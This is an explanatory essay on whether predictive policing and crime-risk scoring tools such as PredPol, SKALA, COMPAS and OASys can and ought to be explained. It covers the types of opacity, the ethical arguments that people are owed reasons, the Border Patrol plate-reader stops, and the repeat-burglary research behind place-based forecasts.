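# Explainability requirements for predictive policing and crime-risk tools

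## Crime-prediction tools, their data and the ways they are opaque

Police forces, courts, prisons and probation services in several countries use statistical models to forecast crime. Place-based tools forecast where and when police will record crime, usually to help commanders decide where to send patrols. Person-based tools score an individual's risk of offending, being rearrested or becoming a victim, and a judge, probation officer or police officer acts on the score. The debate over explainability is about whether anyone can give understandable reasons for the models' outputs, and to whom. Reasons that satisfy a statistician may be useless to a defendant or to a sergeant planning a shift.

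### Tools that forecast places

The simplest place-based tool is the hotspot map. An analyst plots past crimes by address, and the commander sends officers to where they cluster. The method works, to the extent it does, because crime concentrates in a few places. Any officer can check the map against the crime log.

PredPol, which automated crime forecasting, grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles. It became the most widely used predictive policing software in the country, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think-tank review of the American evidence. The software applied a formula borrowed from the study of earthquake aftershocks to records of past crimes, and picked out boxes on the map, each roughly 500 feet across, where it forecast property crime. Patrol officers received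 a printed map of the boxes and were supposed to spend time in them during the shift.

The police of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia built their own tool, SKALA, short for the German for "system for crime analysis and anticipation". Seidensticker and Schwarz (2022), in *Using Forecasting Methods on Crime Data*, describe it from inside the state criminal police office that developed it. The office divided the state into 18,875 residential quarters of about 400 households each. For burglary, SKALA uses the time, place and method of past break-ins and the goods taken, together with data on each quarter's population, buildings, income and transport links. It calculates the probability of burglary in every quarter for the coming week. The police then mark only the riskiest 1.5 per cent or so in each police district, about 280 quarters across the state. The office chose this cut-off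 because each district has a limited number of officers to send, so a marked quarter is not necessarily dangerous in absolute terms. From the start of 2021, every district police authority in the state received the forecasts, according to Polizei NRW's *Further strengthening of data analysis to combat residential burglary in NRW*.

Officers may use forecasts in ways the designers never intended. In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of an American workshop, the law professor Elizabeth Joh gave the example of an officer who concentrates on an area because he remembers several earlier predictions for it, even though there is no current one.

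### Tools that score people

The best-known person-based tool in American courts is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) sets out the calculation as the company's documentation describes it. A questionnaire yields 137 variables about the defendant's criminal record and life, including how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. The software groups answers into subscales, adds these up with two age variables, and converts the total into a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population, so a score of 7 can represent different totals in different counties. COMPAS produces separate scores for general and violent reoffending, which judges may see when they decide on bail or sentence.

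Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use OASys, the Offender Assessment System, which dates from 2002. Staff record facts that cannot change during a sentence, such as criminal history, and circumstances that can, such as accommodation, employment, substance misuse and impulsivity. *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Ministry of Justice evaluation, calls these static and dynamic factors. Several formulas produce separate estimates for different kinds of reoffending, some from static factors alone. The service uses the estimates to set the intensity of supervision and choose rehabilitation programmes, and they also influence the seniority of the probation officer assigned to the case. Computer Weekly (2025) reports 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025 and a database of more than seven million scores.

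People disagree about whether OASys is artificial intelligence. The civil liberties organisation Statewatch called it an AI system in its headline, *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, classes it as an actuarial system, meaning one that uses weighted scoring from national statistics and no AI. The label matters fairly little for explainability, because a weighted score can be as hard to contest as a neural network's output if the person scored cannot see or understand the weights.

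Chicago's police ran the Strategic Subject List from 2012 to 2019. It scored residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of becoming a "party to violence", which covered both shooters and victims. An officer could not tell from the score alone whether a person was expected to shoot someone or be shot. By 2016, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to draw the department's attention. R Street Institute describes how officers visited and warned Robert McDaniel, a man with a limited criminal record, because an algorithm had flagged him.

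### How an offence becomes data

All of these tools depend on police records, which omit many offences. If the owners of a burgled house call the police, the burglary becomes a reported incident. If a passing patrol notices the broken window first, it is a discovered incident. If no patrol notices and the owners see no point in calling, the burglary never enters police data. The law professor Rashida Richardson said at the National Academies workshop that crime data cover only the offences that someone reported or that police identified. The criminologist Charlotte Gill added that a problem can greatly trouble a neighbourhood and still be missing from official figures because residents do not contact the police.

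How crimes enter the data depends on the offence. Police mostly learn of burglaries from victims' calls. Drug possession has no victim to report it, so it tends to enter the data when and where officers stop and search people.

When owners report a burglary, an officer must record a time, even if nobody knows on which night it happened, and choose a legal category, which may be the wrong one. Seidensticker and Schwarz name uncertain times, late reports and legal misjudgements as weaknesses of burglary data. These weaknesses matter because SKALA looks for break-ins close together within 14 days, and a burglary discovered after two weeks may be reported too late to count in the cluster it belonged to.

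The record then joins the training data, the past cases from which software estimates its formula. For a place-based tool, the record adds one to the quarter's count, whoever committed the crime. A person-based tool needs data that link the crime to a person, so police have to identify a suspect and arrest him. For the OASys predictors, a court also has to convict him, because they forecast what Craik and colleagues call proven reoffending. If the burglar gets away, the break-in still counts as a crime in the data on places, but in the data on people he appears not to have offended. Both kinds of data are proxies, with recorded crime standing in for crime and conviction standing in for offending.

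### Secrecy, complexity and the reader's skill

A model is opaque when a reader cannot tell how it gets from its inputs to its output. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three causes: the owner may keep the workings secret, the reader may lack the skill to understand them, or the model may be so large and complex that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

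Secrecy does not require complexity. The COMPAS documentation gives the violence score as a plain sum, in which each *w* is a weight:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Anyone with the five weights and the subscale values could calculate the score by hand. Northpointe does not publish the weights, and the documentation lists the questions used for each subscale but not how the answers are combined.

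Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the formula from records in Broward County, Florida. They looked at people with no known criminal history who were at their first arrest. Factors other than age should add as little as possible to these people's scores, so plotting the scores against age should show what age contributes. If the documentation is right, the plot should be a straight line. Instead, the raw general score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. They present this as a conjecture. They had none of the answers behind the education and substance-abuse subscales, and only the company can check the result. Still, it is odd for a court to use a score when outside scientists have to infer from a scatter plot how a defendant's age counts. The team also found defendants with long criminal histories and low scores, and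 could not determine whether the cause was a typing error, a miscalculation or the formula itself.

The Ministry of Justice publishes a great deal about how well the English predictors perform, but much of it is hard for non-specialists to use. The appendices to its 2024 evaluation (Ministry of Justice, 2024) contain about 80 pages of result tables. To use them, a reader has to understand Harrell's C-index, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than another who did not, or who did so later. Craik and colleagues supply a glossary and a plainer summary, which reports, for instance, that the two predictors of sexual reoffending gave estimates that were too low. A journalist or a barrister could work with these, but a person on probation with no statistician to help can do little with the tables, even though they are public.

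A tool can also be opaque because its model is complex. SKALA's developers began with decision trees and moved on to random forests. A decision tree is a branching series of questions (was there a burglary within 500 metres in the past fortnight? are most of the buildings detached?), and a patient reader can trace any forecast through it. A random forest grows many such trees, often hundreds, on random portions of the data and combines their predictions. Even if a police force published every tree and taught every officer to read one, no one could give a short, true explanation of why the forest ranked one street above another.

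### Transparency, interpretable models and explanations

Transparency, meaning the disclosure of facts about a tool, remedies secrecy but only sometimes remedies other kinds of opacity. HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator* is a public record of a tool that the prison service of England and Wales uses to estimate how many violent incidents a prisoner is at risk of being involved in over the next year. It lists the tool's main inputs as age and past behaviour in custody. A prisoner who reads the record learns which facts affect his estimate, but not why it is higher than his cellmate's.

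An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow. For example, a table might give two points to anyone under 25 and one point for each earlier conviction, up to four. A 22-year-old with three earlier convictions would get five points, could see where each came from, and could object if one of the convictions belonged to somebody else. Nobody would need a separate explanation of the table. Rudin and colleagues point to similar published models, based on age and counts of past crimes, that a judge could memorise.

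A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a second method produces afterwards. A common approach is to vary the inputs, record how the score changes and list the inputs that changed it most. If the list gives each input a share of the credit for the prediction, it is called a feature attribution. Because the explanation comes from a different calculation than the score, it can sound plausible and still be wrong. Its fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes.

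An auditor or legislator usually wants to know which inputs the model uses and how much each one counts across the whole population. A defendant wants to know what produced his own score, and the general account may not explain that. In the imagined table, youth matters a good deal across the population but adds nothing to the score of a forty-year-old man, who needs to know how his convictions affected it.

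### Use in 2025 and 2026

Most of the famous American programmes have closed. Los Angeles ended its person-focused programme, LASER, in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020. Chicago shut its list in 2019. The sheriff's office of Pasco County, Florida, which had sent deputies on repeated visits to the homes of predicted offenders, agreed in a 2024 settlement never to run anything similar again. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took over PredPol's customers. R Street Institute sees prediction moving into larger suites of police software more than being abandoned. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes the growing use of AI to sort and search footage, social media records and case files. Some of the newer forecasting is hard to see from outside. In September 2026, for example, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page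 relayed a 404 Media investigation of Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull drivers over. In Europe, *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems* (Wahl, 2025) summarises Statewatch's research on place-focused and person-focused systems in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. It is unclear whether SKALA is still running, because *Aktueller Stand beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der nordrhein-westfälischen Polizei* (Ministerium des Innern NRW, 2025), the interior minister's account of the state's police AI, covers image analysis, translation and document search but names no crime-forecasting tool. Risk scoring of people on probation looks more likely to continue. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues expect a new system, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths, to replace OASys during 2026 and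 to keep using actuarial reoffending data. The UK government's *Prisons and probation* page dates the national launch of the new system's sentence-planning part to April.

### The positions in dispute

Many ethicists hold that the state owes reasons to anyone it stops, detains or supervises because of a prediction, even if the prediction is accurate. There is also a practical, criminological case for explanation, since police who do not know why a burglary is likely on a particular street will not know what to do about it beyond sending a patrol car. Others think the lack of an explanation is no reason to give up a tool that forecasts well and whose errors and effects stand up to an outcome audit, which tests a tool without looking inside the model. The most hostile critics hold that explanation cannot rescue these tools, because a clear account of the formula changes neither the police records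 behind it nor the power police exercise on the basis of it.

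## The ethical case: people are owed reasons for the use of police power

The claim that the state owes people reasons rests in large part on the fact that nobody can opt out of police power. A customer refused by one bank can try another, but a driver cannot choose a different police force. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, by the philosophers Purves and Davis, starts from the premise that because the state has a monopoly on force, citizens have to rely on the police and courts for security and justice, whether or not they trust them. Four arguments derive a duty to explain from this dependence. They do not all require the same thing, and some require less than an interpretable model.

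### Correcting a mistake

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, went before the parole board in 2016 with a high COMPAS score. He had seen his completed questionnaire and disputed an answer about his disciplinary record in prison. The board refused him parole. He could not show how much the disputed answer had raised his score, because the weights were a trade secret. Purves and Davis, relying on the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler's account, write that an input error led to the refusal. That may well be right, but nobody could check it without the weights.

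The argument from contestation generalises his complaint:

1. The state may not withhold a person's liberty because of a mistake that he had no fair chance to correct.
2. To correct a mistake in a score, he has to find it and show that it made a difference.
3. If the grounds of the score are hidden, he cannot do both.

So a public body that relies on a score must show the person its grounds.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Rodríguez found the mistake because he could read the form. Someone with access to the software could then have corrected the answer, rerun the calculation and compared the two scores to see whether the mistake mattered. This would not have required revealing the weights, and it would also work on a random forest. To challenge a wrong answer, then, the prisoner needs to see the inputs and have a right to a recalculation.

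For other complaints, a person has to know which answers count and roughly how much. A man may accept that every answer on his form is true and still object that trouble finding a job above the minimum wage should not help to keep him in prison. Eric Loomis made this broader kind of complaint in Wisconsin when he objected to the secret method behind the COMPAS score used at his sentencing. An interpretable model would have helped both Loomis and Rodríguez, who could have used a points table to recalculate his own score in prison.

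### Rules a person can act on

People can contest a decision only after it has been made. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), also considers people who have yet to face one. She starts from an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue one's aims within the institutions they run. Because people can do neither without knowing the rules, she argues that institutions that make serious decisions about people who cannot avoid them owe those people an explanation of the rules and of how the rules applied to them.

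How useful an explanation is depends on which factors the score uses. Someone on probation in England might learn that unstable housing and drug use are raising his OASys risk estimate, and could try to change them. If a formula uses only his age and criminal history, understanding it gives him no way to lower his score, but he could still argue that the formula is unfair.

The Chicago list gave residents good grounds for such an argument. The algorithm was confidential, but *Human rights requirements for person-based predictive policing* (Warso, 2022) reports that, according to the available information, a resident's score depended partly on other people in his social network. A young man might want to know that his friendships could bring the police to his door, and he might reasonably object to that.

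The usual argument for secrecy is that people who know the rules will game them. This argument is much stronger for some police intelligence than for a risk score in court. US Customs and Border Protection, the parent agency of the Border Patrol, used it to oppose the release of records on its number plate readers in Texas. It has some force there, because a smuggler who learned that a same-day return trip draws attention could stay the night. With a risk score, nobody can change his age or his past convictions, and if a man on probation lowers his estimated risk by finding a flat and giving up drugs, he has done what the probation service wants.

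### Trust and legitimacy

A tool might treat every individual correctly and still damage the institution that uses it. Purves and Davis argue for this as follows:

1. The authority of a police force or court depends on its being trustworthy.
2. To be fully trustworthy it must be competent, its procedures must make officials serve the people who depend on them, and it must give those people good reason to believe both things.
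3. A force that relies on an opaque tool has trouble giving them that reason.

So opaque tools weaken the authority of the institutions that use them.

They compare the police to a teacher. A teacher may mark essays impartially, but if she returns them without comments, her students have little evidence that she did. Residents may have a similar worry about a police force, which could train a tool on arrest records that reflect prejudice, leave race out of the inputs, and then defend the resulting patrols as race-blind. Residents who cannot examine the tool cannot rule this out, so they have less reason to trust even an honest force.

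Purves and Davis add a fourth kind of opacity, implementation opacity, to Burrell's three. People may know how a tool works but not what part it plays in decisions about them. Purves and Davis write that many defendants are surprised to learn that an algorithm will influence their sentences.

Their first premise has two versions. In the version social scientists use, an institution is legitimate if people regard it as legitimate. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people who regarded legal authorities as legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law and asking those authorities for help. Police need that help, because they solve few crimes without witnesses. Opaque tools could plausibly make people less willing to cooperate, but there is little evidence that opacity in particular has this effect. Purves and Davis cite a survey in which 61 per cent of black Americans and 49 per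 cent of white Americans thought risk scores unfair to people up for parole, but that finding is about fairness, and the respondents might have disliked a transparent points table just as much.

A police force could also raise its perceived legitimacy with a soothing but false explanation. Purves and Davis accept that deception cannot give anyone moral authority, so they offer a second version in which the institution must actually deserve trust. They argue that several theories of political authority lead to this requirement. On a social contract theory, for instance, rational people would not hand power to a state that was incompetent or indifferent to their dependence on it.

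Even if all this is right, the public may not need explanations. Most people trust MRI scanners without understanding them. Purves and Davis reply that courts are different because fair treatment is part of a court's purpose. Yet they propose regular audits by outside experts with access to the source code, and a legal requirement that public bodies buy only tools that experts can audit. A resident could have good reason to trust a tool because a competent inspector had examined it, even if she couldn't follow the code herself. Their argument supports transparency and independent inspection, but it supports requiring interpretable models only if inspectors cannot properly examine complex ones.

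Concern about injustice is one reason inspectors must examine how a tool calculates its scores. Suppose that black pupils in a city went to worse schools and left earlier, and that leaving school early predicts reoffending. A score that uses education may be accurate and still turn one injustice into grounds for another, which the law professor Deborah Hellman calls compounding injustice. An inspector would have trouble detecting this from the scores and rearrests alone. She would need a list of the inputs and probably their weights.

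Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that the state owes explanations to citizens at large as well as to the person subject to its power. He holds that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine whether those in power are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Even if a prisoner receives a full explanation and is satisfied with it, the public still needs one, because it may have good reason to object to how the state treats prisoners.

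Lazar's condition applies especially well to secret programmes. After the Associated Press reported in November 2025 on the Border Patrol's monitoring of drivers, Senator Ed Markey had to write to the agency to ask how it used its plate readers. In the letter, quoted in OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025), he objected to the lack of transparency, accountability and clear limits. An agency can have good reason to hide a camera's location, but it is much harder to see why it should hide how often its flags lead police to search innocent people.

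### Suspicion about one driver

The fourth argument concerns an officer's decision to stop somebody. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, starts from the principle that police must have evidence of wrongdoing before they act against a person. If software flags someone as suspicious and the officer cannot explain why, he has no evidence to offer that person, his sergeant or a judge, so he should not make the stop based on the flag.

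The Border Patrol programme tests this argument on a large scale. Tau and Burke (2025) investigated it for the Associated Press in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*. Cameras photograph number plates, in some places from inside traffic barrels, and software flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car. Back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region can arouse suspicion. Tau and Burke could not find out how the software defines a quick turnaround or an odd route.

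The driver seldom hears any of this. The local officer finds a traffic offence, such as a missed signal or a dangling air freshener, and gives that as the reason. Police call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, because they keep the federal tip out of the official account. In February 2025 an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Border Patrol had asked for the stop. Gutierrez Lugo was carrying parcels and several thousand dollars in customers' cash to the border for a small haulage company. Officers found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. Prosecutors brought no charges, and his employer says it spent about $20,000 on legal fees.

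Such tips can come from financial data as well as plate readers. Techdirt describes how police in Montana stopped Kyle Olson for an obstructed number plate and charged him with drink-driving. Olson learned the real origin of the stop from a government document he received during his court case. A Border Patrol agent had seen "financial activity patterns" that he associated with drug dealing.

Alek Schott's case went furthest. In 2022 Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight, went to a business meeting and drove home. At Border Patrol's request, deputies from Bexar County stopped him, held him at the roadside for more than an hour and found nothing. One deputy, Joel Babb, said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott sued. According to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program*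 (2026), a statement from his lawyers, a federal jury in September 2026 found the county liable for an unconstitutional scheme of traffic stops. Putman (2026) reports in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the verdict depended on evidence that the alleged traffic violation never happened and that the stop followed from county policy or custom. Schott could win by showing that the pretext was false, which a driver who really had forgotten to signal could not do.

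A travel pattern is clearly evidence about a particular person in one sense. Schott did make that trip, so the flag concerned his own conduct. A former Border Patrol official told Tau and Burke that the system was a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents used to form in the field about smugglers' routes. Either way, agents infer what a particular driver may be doing from what smugglers tend to do. The problem with the inference about Schott is that many innocent people make short trips to the border region.

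It therefore matters how often the flags are right. One former agent claimed that he found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. If the 85 per cent held across the programme, the stops would be far easier to defend, with or without an explanation. Nobody outside the agency can tell, because it does not publish the figures. It told the Associated Press that strict policies and the law govern its plate readers, and that it cannot give operational details for national security reasons.

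An explanation would not have made the reason for searching Schott's car any stronger, but it would have let him respond. "You drove to Carrizo Springs and came back the next day" is clear, and he could have answered it by mentioning his meeting, though it is a poor reason to search a car. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes a driver who got that chance. An officer stopped Grace Knowles on a road trip in September 2025, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane, and asked her to prove that she had come from New Orleans. When she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum, he relaxed and told her that her travel patterns had looked suspicious and that his system had no record of her in the city. The camera data was incomplete, and she could fill the gap once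 he asked about the right thing. By contrast, when border officers questioned a Californian grandmother about the time she spent at casinos, the reason she remembers them giving was "It just seems suspicious", which contains nothing specific to rebut.

### Does the case reach patrol maps?

A place-based tool does not make decisions about individuals, so when SKALA marks a residential quarter, no resident has a score to correct. Warso similarly argues that, under human rights law, calculating a person's risk score clearly interferes with their rights, while the interference from a heat map made from aggregated data is less direct and harder to prove.

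The argument about suspicion does apply to an officer who follows the map. If he stops a man in a marked area, he still needs a reason that concerns that man. A forecast that burglary is likely on a street applies equally to everyone walking down it, including the people whose houses are at risk. Explaining the forecast would not give the officer a reason to stop this man, because even a perfect explanation would be about the street.

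In *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, Purves argues that residents as a group also have a claim. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that police data are unbiased, officers behave properly and the forecasts are accurate. Even then, more patrols mean more contact with police, which raises the risk that officers will mistakenly stop, search, arrest or even shoot someone innocent. If the areas marked for patrol are mostly black, innocent black residents carry more of that risk for the sake of everyone's security. Purves thinks this is unfair for the same reason that racial profiling is.

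A serious objection is that the people who bear the extra burden may also gain the most. Purves takes it from the philosopher David Boonin and from Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser's work on racial profiling. In 2015, black Americans were about 13 per cent of the population and 52 per cent of the homicide victims whose race the FBI recorded. If patrols prevent killings in black neighbourhoods, most of the people they save will be black.

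Purves answers with a thought experiment by the philosopher Jonathan Parry. A man is sawing through the cable of a lift, and a passer-by could save the passenger by shooting the man. The passenger, a committed pacifist, refuses to be defended this way. Parry concludes that the rescuer may no longer justify the shooting by the good it would do the passenger, because the passenger decides how others may defend his life. Purves applies this to police patrols, arguing that the benefit to a resident counts in favour of a patrol only if she has not validly refused it. He also thinks many black Americans could refuse with good reason, because they have evidence that police mistreat black people, and parents have a duty to protect their sons from that risk.

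The principle gives people who refuse less power than it first seems to. In Parry's second case, four of the five passengers refuse, and the rescuer may still shoot for the sake of the fifth. Purves cites a Gallup poll in which 81 per cent of black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did, and 19 per cent wanted less. The benefits to that majority would still count, and they might well outweigh the burdens. But the poll was about police in general, and Purves could find no survey on predictive policing.

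So the police would have to ask residents to agree, but residents cannot give informed agreement to a practice that nobody can describe to them. A force that cannot explain its forecasts also cannot answer residents' suspicions. Purves concedes that a human crime analyst may be less transparent than software, though residents can at least ask the analyst to justify her methods. However, residents need fairly little information in order to agree. They would want to know which crimes the forecasts cover, how often the forecasts are right and what officers will do when they arrive, and a force could tell them all of this even if the model were very complex.

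### Whether explanations have ethical value

The arguments so far assume that explanations are worth having. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (*Journal of Human-Technology Relations*, 2025), Robbins argues that the explanations current techniques produce are not. He divides AI outputs by whether anyone can check them. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can check with a biopsy. The biopsy gives her control over the diagnosis, and in his view, knowing which features of the mole led to the classification adds nothing of ethical value.

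Other outputs cannot be checked this way. No later event can prove that a company hired the best candidate, because someone it rejected might have done better. Robbins thinks that in such cases people need to evaluate the reasoning itself, which a post hoc explanation does not give them. He compares such an explanation to an outside committee's guess about why a hiring committee chose as it did, based only on the applications and the result. Such an explanation might miss the most worrying cases, in which a model combines innocent-looking inputs into a proxy for race that no human would recognise.

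The biopsy argument does not carry over well to policing. A doctor checks the software's answer with a test that the patient can agree to and that serves his own health. To check a plate-reader flag, police have to stop the car and search it, but they need a reason to hold the driver at the roadside for that hour. Predictions of reoffending are even harder to check, because a parole board can find out whether a prisoner would reoffend only by releasing him. If it refuses, it never learns whether it was wrong. In both cases, people need to assess the grounds for the output before anyone can verify it.

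Robbins's other argument is harder to answer, but it is narrower than his abstract suggests. Near the beginning he sets interpretable models aside because, he says, the field exists to deal with models that lack built-in explanations. At the end he recommends avoiding black-box models wherever interpretability is required. His argument therefore doesn't defeat the argument from contestation, and even supports it, since a prisoner with a points table needs no post hoc explanation.

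Robbins is largely right about opaque models. Rodríguez would have gained little from a generated list of the factors that probably mattered, since he already knew which answer was in dispute and needed to know how it affected his score. Someone with access to the model can change an input and see what happens, so Robbins goes too far when he says that nobody can judge whether such a list is correct. But Rodríguez would have done better to ask for that test than for the list.

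### Who is owed what

The person a crime-risk tool scores has the strongest claim to a detailed explanation. The state owes him the facts it recorded about him, in time to dispute them, and an account of which ones raised his score. That account must describe the calculation actually run, since he may stay in prison because of it. If any of the facts turn out to be false, the state also owes him a new calculation. A driver should be told the real reason for a stop. Police may have grounds to delay telling him during an investigation, but hardly to withhold the reason permanently once they have searched his car and found nothing.

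An officer needs to know what a flag means, which facts produced it and what the data might have missed, though he can manage without the formula. Laperruque cites the testimony of an American deportation officer who used ELITE, Palantir software that rates how likely a target is to be at an address. The officer described it as "kind of like Google Maps". He did not know what data its recommendations were based on, and one of them had led to a raid. An officer in that position cannot tell when a lead is out of date, or explain to a family why he is at their door.

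Courts need the same information as the person scored, plus the tool's method, its error rates and an honest account of how the case began. Babb testified that he wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports when a stop came from another agency's tip. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to keep details of its plate readers out of court. When the real reason for a stop is disclosed, a judge can rule on it. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma deputy began following a rental car only because it had California plates, and the judge threw out the evidence.

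The police owe a neighbourhood a public account of what the forecasts are for, which records go into them, how often they are wrong and what the extra patrols have done. They also owe residents a chance to object before the patrols begin. Residents have no claim to see anyone's file, and few would want the code, which outside auditors can inspect on their behalf. A force could provide all of this for a random forest almost as easily as for a hotspot map.

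## The criminological case: preventing crime requires knowing why it is expected

Many criminologists object on practical grounds that police who receive a forecast without a reason know where to go but not what to do there. Tseloni and Pease (2003), in *Repeat Personal Victimization*, argued that there is limited scope for preventing repeat victimization while so little is known about why it happens to the same people.

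Researchers have spent far more effort on forecasting crime than on studying how to respond to it. At the workshop reported in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe described prediction as a first step towards working out why crime happens in an area and what to do about it. Youngsub Lee, another speaker, had reviewed 161 studies of place-based tools with his colleagues. In 155 of them, the researchers mainly tested forecasts against past data and did not consider which police actions, if any, could reduce the crimes.

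### Two causes of the same hotspot

If a row of houses has five burglaries in a year and the software marks it as a hotspot, the first burglary may have led to the others. Having learned the layout and the way in, the burglar may have come back for what he had left behind, tried a similar house next door, or told a friend. Criminologists call this a boost, because the burglary itself raises the risk of another. Boosts do happen. Morgan's *Repeat Burglary in a Perth Suburb* cites interviews with convicted burglars in Cambridge, many of whom had gone back to the same home. Almost half had acted on first-hand information from another burglar.

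The other possibility is that the houses were always easy targets. Perhaps they back on to an unlit alley, and five burglars who had never met each noticed it. In that case the first burglary was a sign, or flag, of a risk that was already there, and did not make the second more likely.

Flags can look very much like boosts. On a hypothetical road of 100 houses, ten have a 30 per cent chance of a burglary each year, ninety have a 2 per cent chance, and no burglary affects any other. In the first year, about five houses will be burgled, about three of them from the high-risk ten. Those five houses then have an average risk of about 20 per cent in the second year, four times the average for the road. Morgan cites a study of Saskatoon, in Canada, which found that burgled households were almost four times as likely as others to have another burglary, but that ratio alone cannot show whether burglars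 were coming back.

The two causes need different responses. If burglars are returning, the danger is urgent but brief, so somebody should repair the door within days, warn the neighbours and perhaps patrol for a few weeks. Detectives should also look for one offender or group. If the alley is the cause, the risk will be the same after a month-long patrol ends. The council should light or gate the alley, and houses that haven't been burgled need better locks as much as those that have.

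In the 1980s, the well-funded Kirkholt project near Manchester strengthened the doors and windows of burgled homes and organised "cocoon watches", in which the nearest neighbours looked out for burglars. Farrell and Pease (2017), in *Preventing repeat and near repeat crime concentrations*, report that repeat burglaries stopped and the overall burglary rate fell sharply. Other areas could not get the same result simply by copying the tactics. Burglary fell in 17 of the 24 similar later projects they chart, but results varied widely. This is why the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understanding Your Local Repeat Victimization Pattern* advises police to analyse the local pattern before they design a response.

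### Telling the causes apart

The timing of repeat burglaries is the best clue to their cause. If burglars return, repeats should cluster in the weeks after a burglary and then become less frequent, whereas a lasting weakness should produce them at a steady rate. Morgan looked for these patterns in five years of police records from a small suburb he calls Parkville. In one part, Newville, the risk of a repeat was very high in the first month and low for the rest of the year. The adjacent part, Oldville, had no early spike, but its risk was higher than Newville's in almost every later month. Morgan concluded that Newville's victims should concentrate on short-term protection, while prevention in Oldville had to deal with lasting risks. Some of Newville's quick repeats were at blocks of flats where the records did not identify the flat, so a few may have been burglaries of neighbours.

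In the figures for the whole suburb, the risk of a repeat burglary fell for more than two years, which is far too long for returning burglars to be a likely explanation. Morgan's explanation is that burgled houses in Oldville tended to be burgled again sooner, so the houses not yet burgled again were increasingly the safer ones in Newville. An analyst who pooled the data could have mistaken this mixture of safe and unsafe houses for a slowly fading boost in risk.

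Even so, simulations suggest that boosts are common. Johnson (2008), in *Repeat Burglary Victimisation*, simulated burglaries in a set of imaginary homes. Differences between homes alone produced realistic clusters on the map, but he had to add something like contagion to reproduce the timing of repeats. *Measuring and Modeling Repeat and Near-Repeat Burglary Effects* (2009) reached a similar conclusion from burglaries in Long Beach, California.

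It is harder to say how much of a particular hotspot is due to each cause. The earthquake formula behind PredPol seems made for the purpose, because it has a separate term for each:

expected crime rate at a place and time = background rate of the place + sum of the boosts from earlier crimes nearby

Each boost fades with time and distance. In *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017) extended this kind of model by calculating the background rate from facts about the neighbourhood, such as population density and home ownership. They fitted it to 2,892 burglaries recorded in Pittsburgh over a year and estimated that each burglary led to, or at least predicted, another 0.59 burglaries nearby.

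That number fell when they added more neighbourhood facts to the model. They then simulated crimes for which they knew the true answer and left a relevant feature of the area out of the analysis. The estimated number of follow-on crimes was too high by 0.18 on average, and the boosts seemed to last 70 per cent longer than they really did. No police force can measure everything that makes a house easy to burgle, so a force that trusts the formula's two terms will tend to blame returning burglars for some burglaries that happened because of features such as unlit alleys.

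### The theories inside the models

Designers usually start from a theory of why crime clusters. PredPol relied on the theory of near-repeat victimisation, which holds that for a few weeks after a burglary, the burgled house and those around it are at greater risk. The theory doesn't establish what causes this pattern. At the National Academies workshop, the law professor Andrew Ferguson said that property crimes may seem contagious because the same group commits them or because something about the place encourages more. PredPol would mark the same box on the map in either case, so police can't tell from the map which explanation applies.

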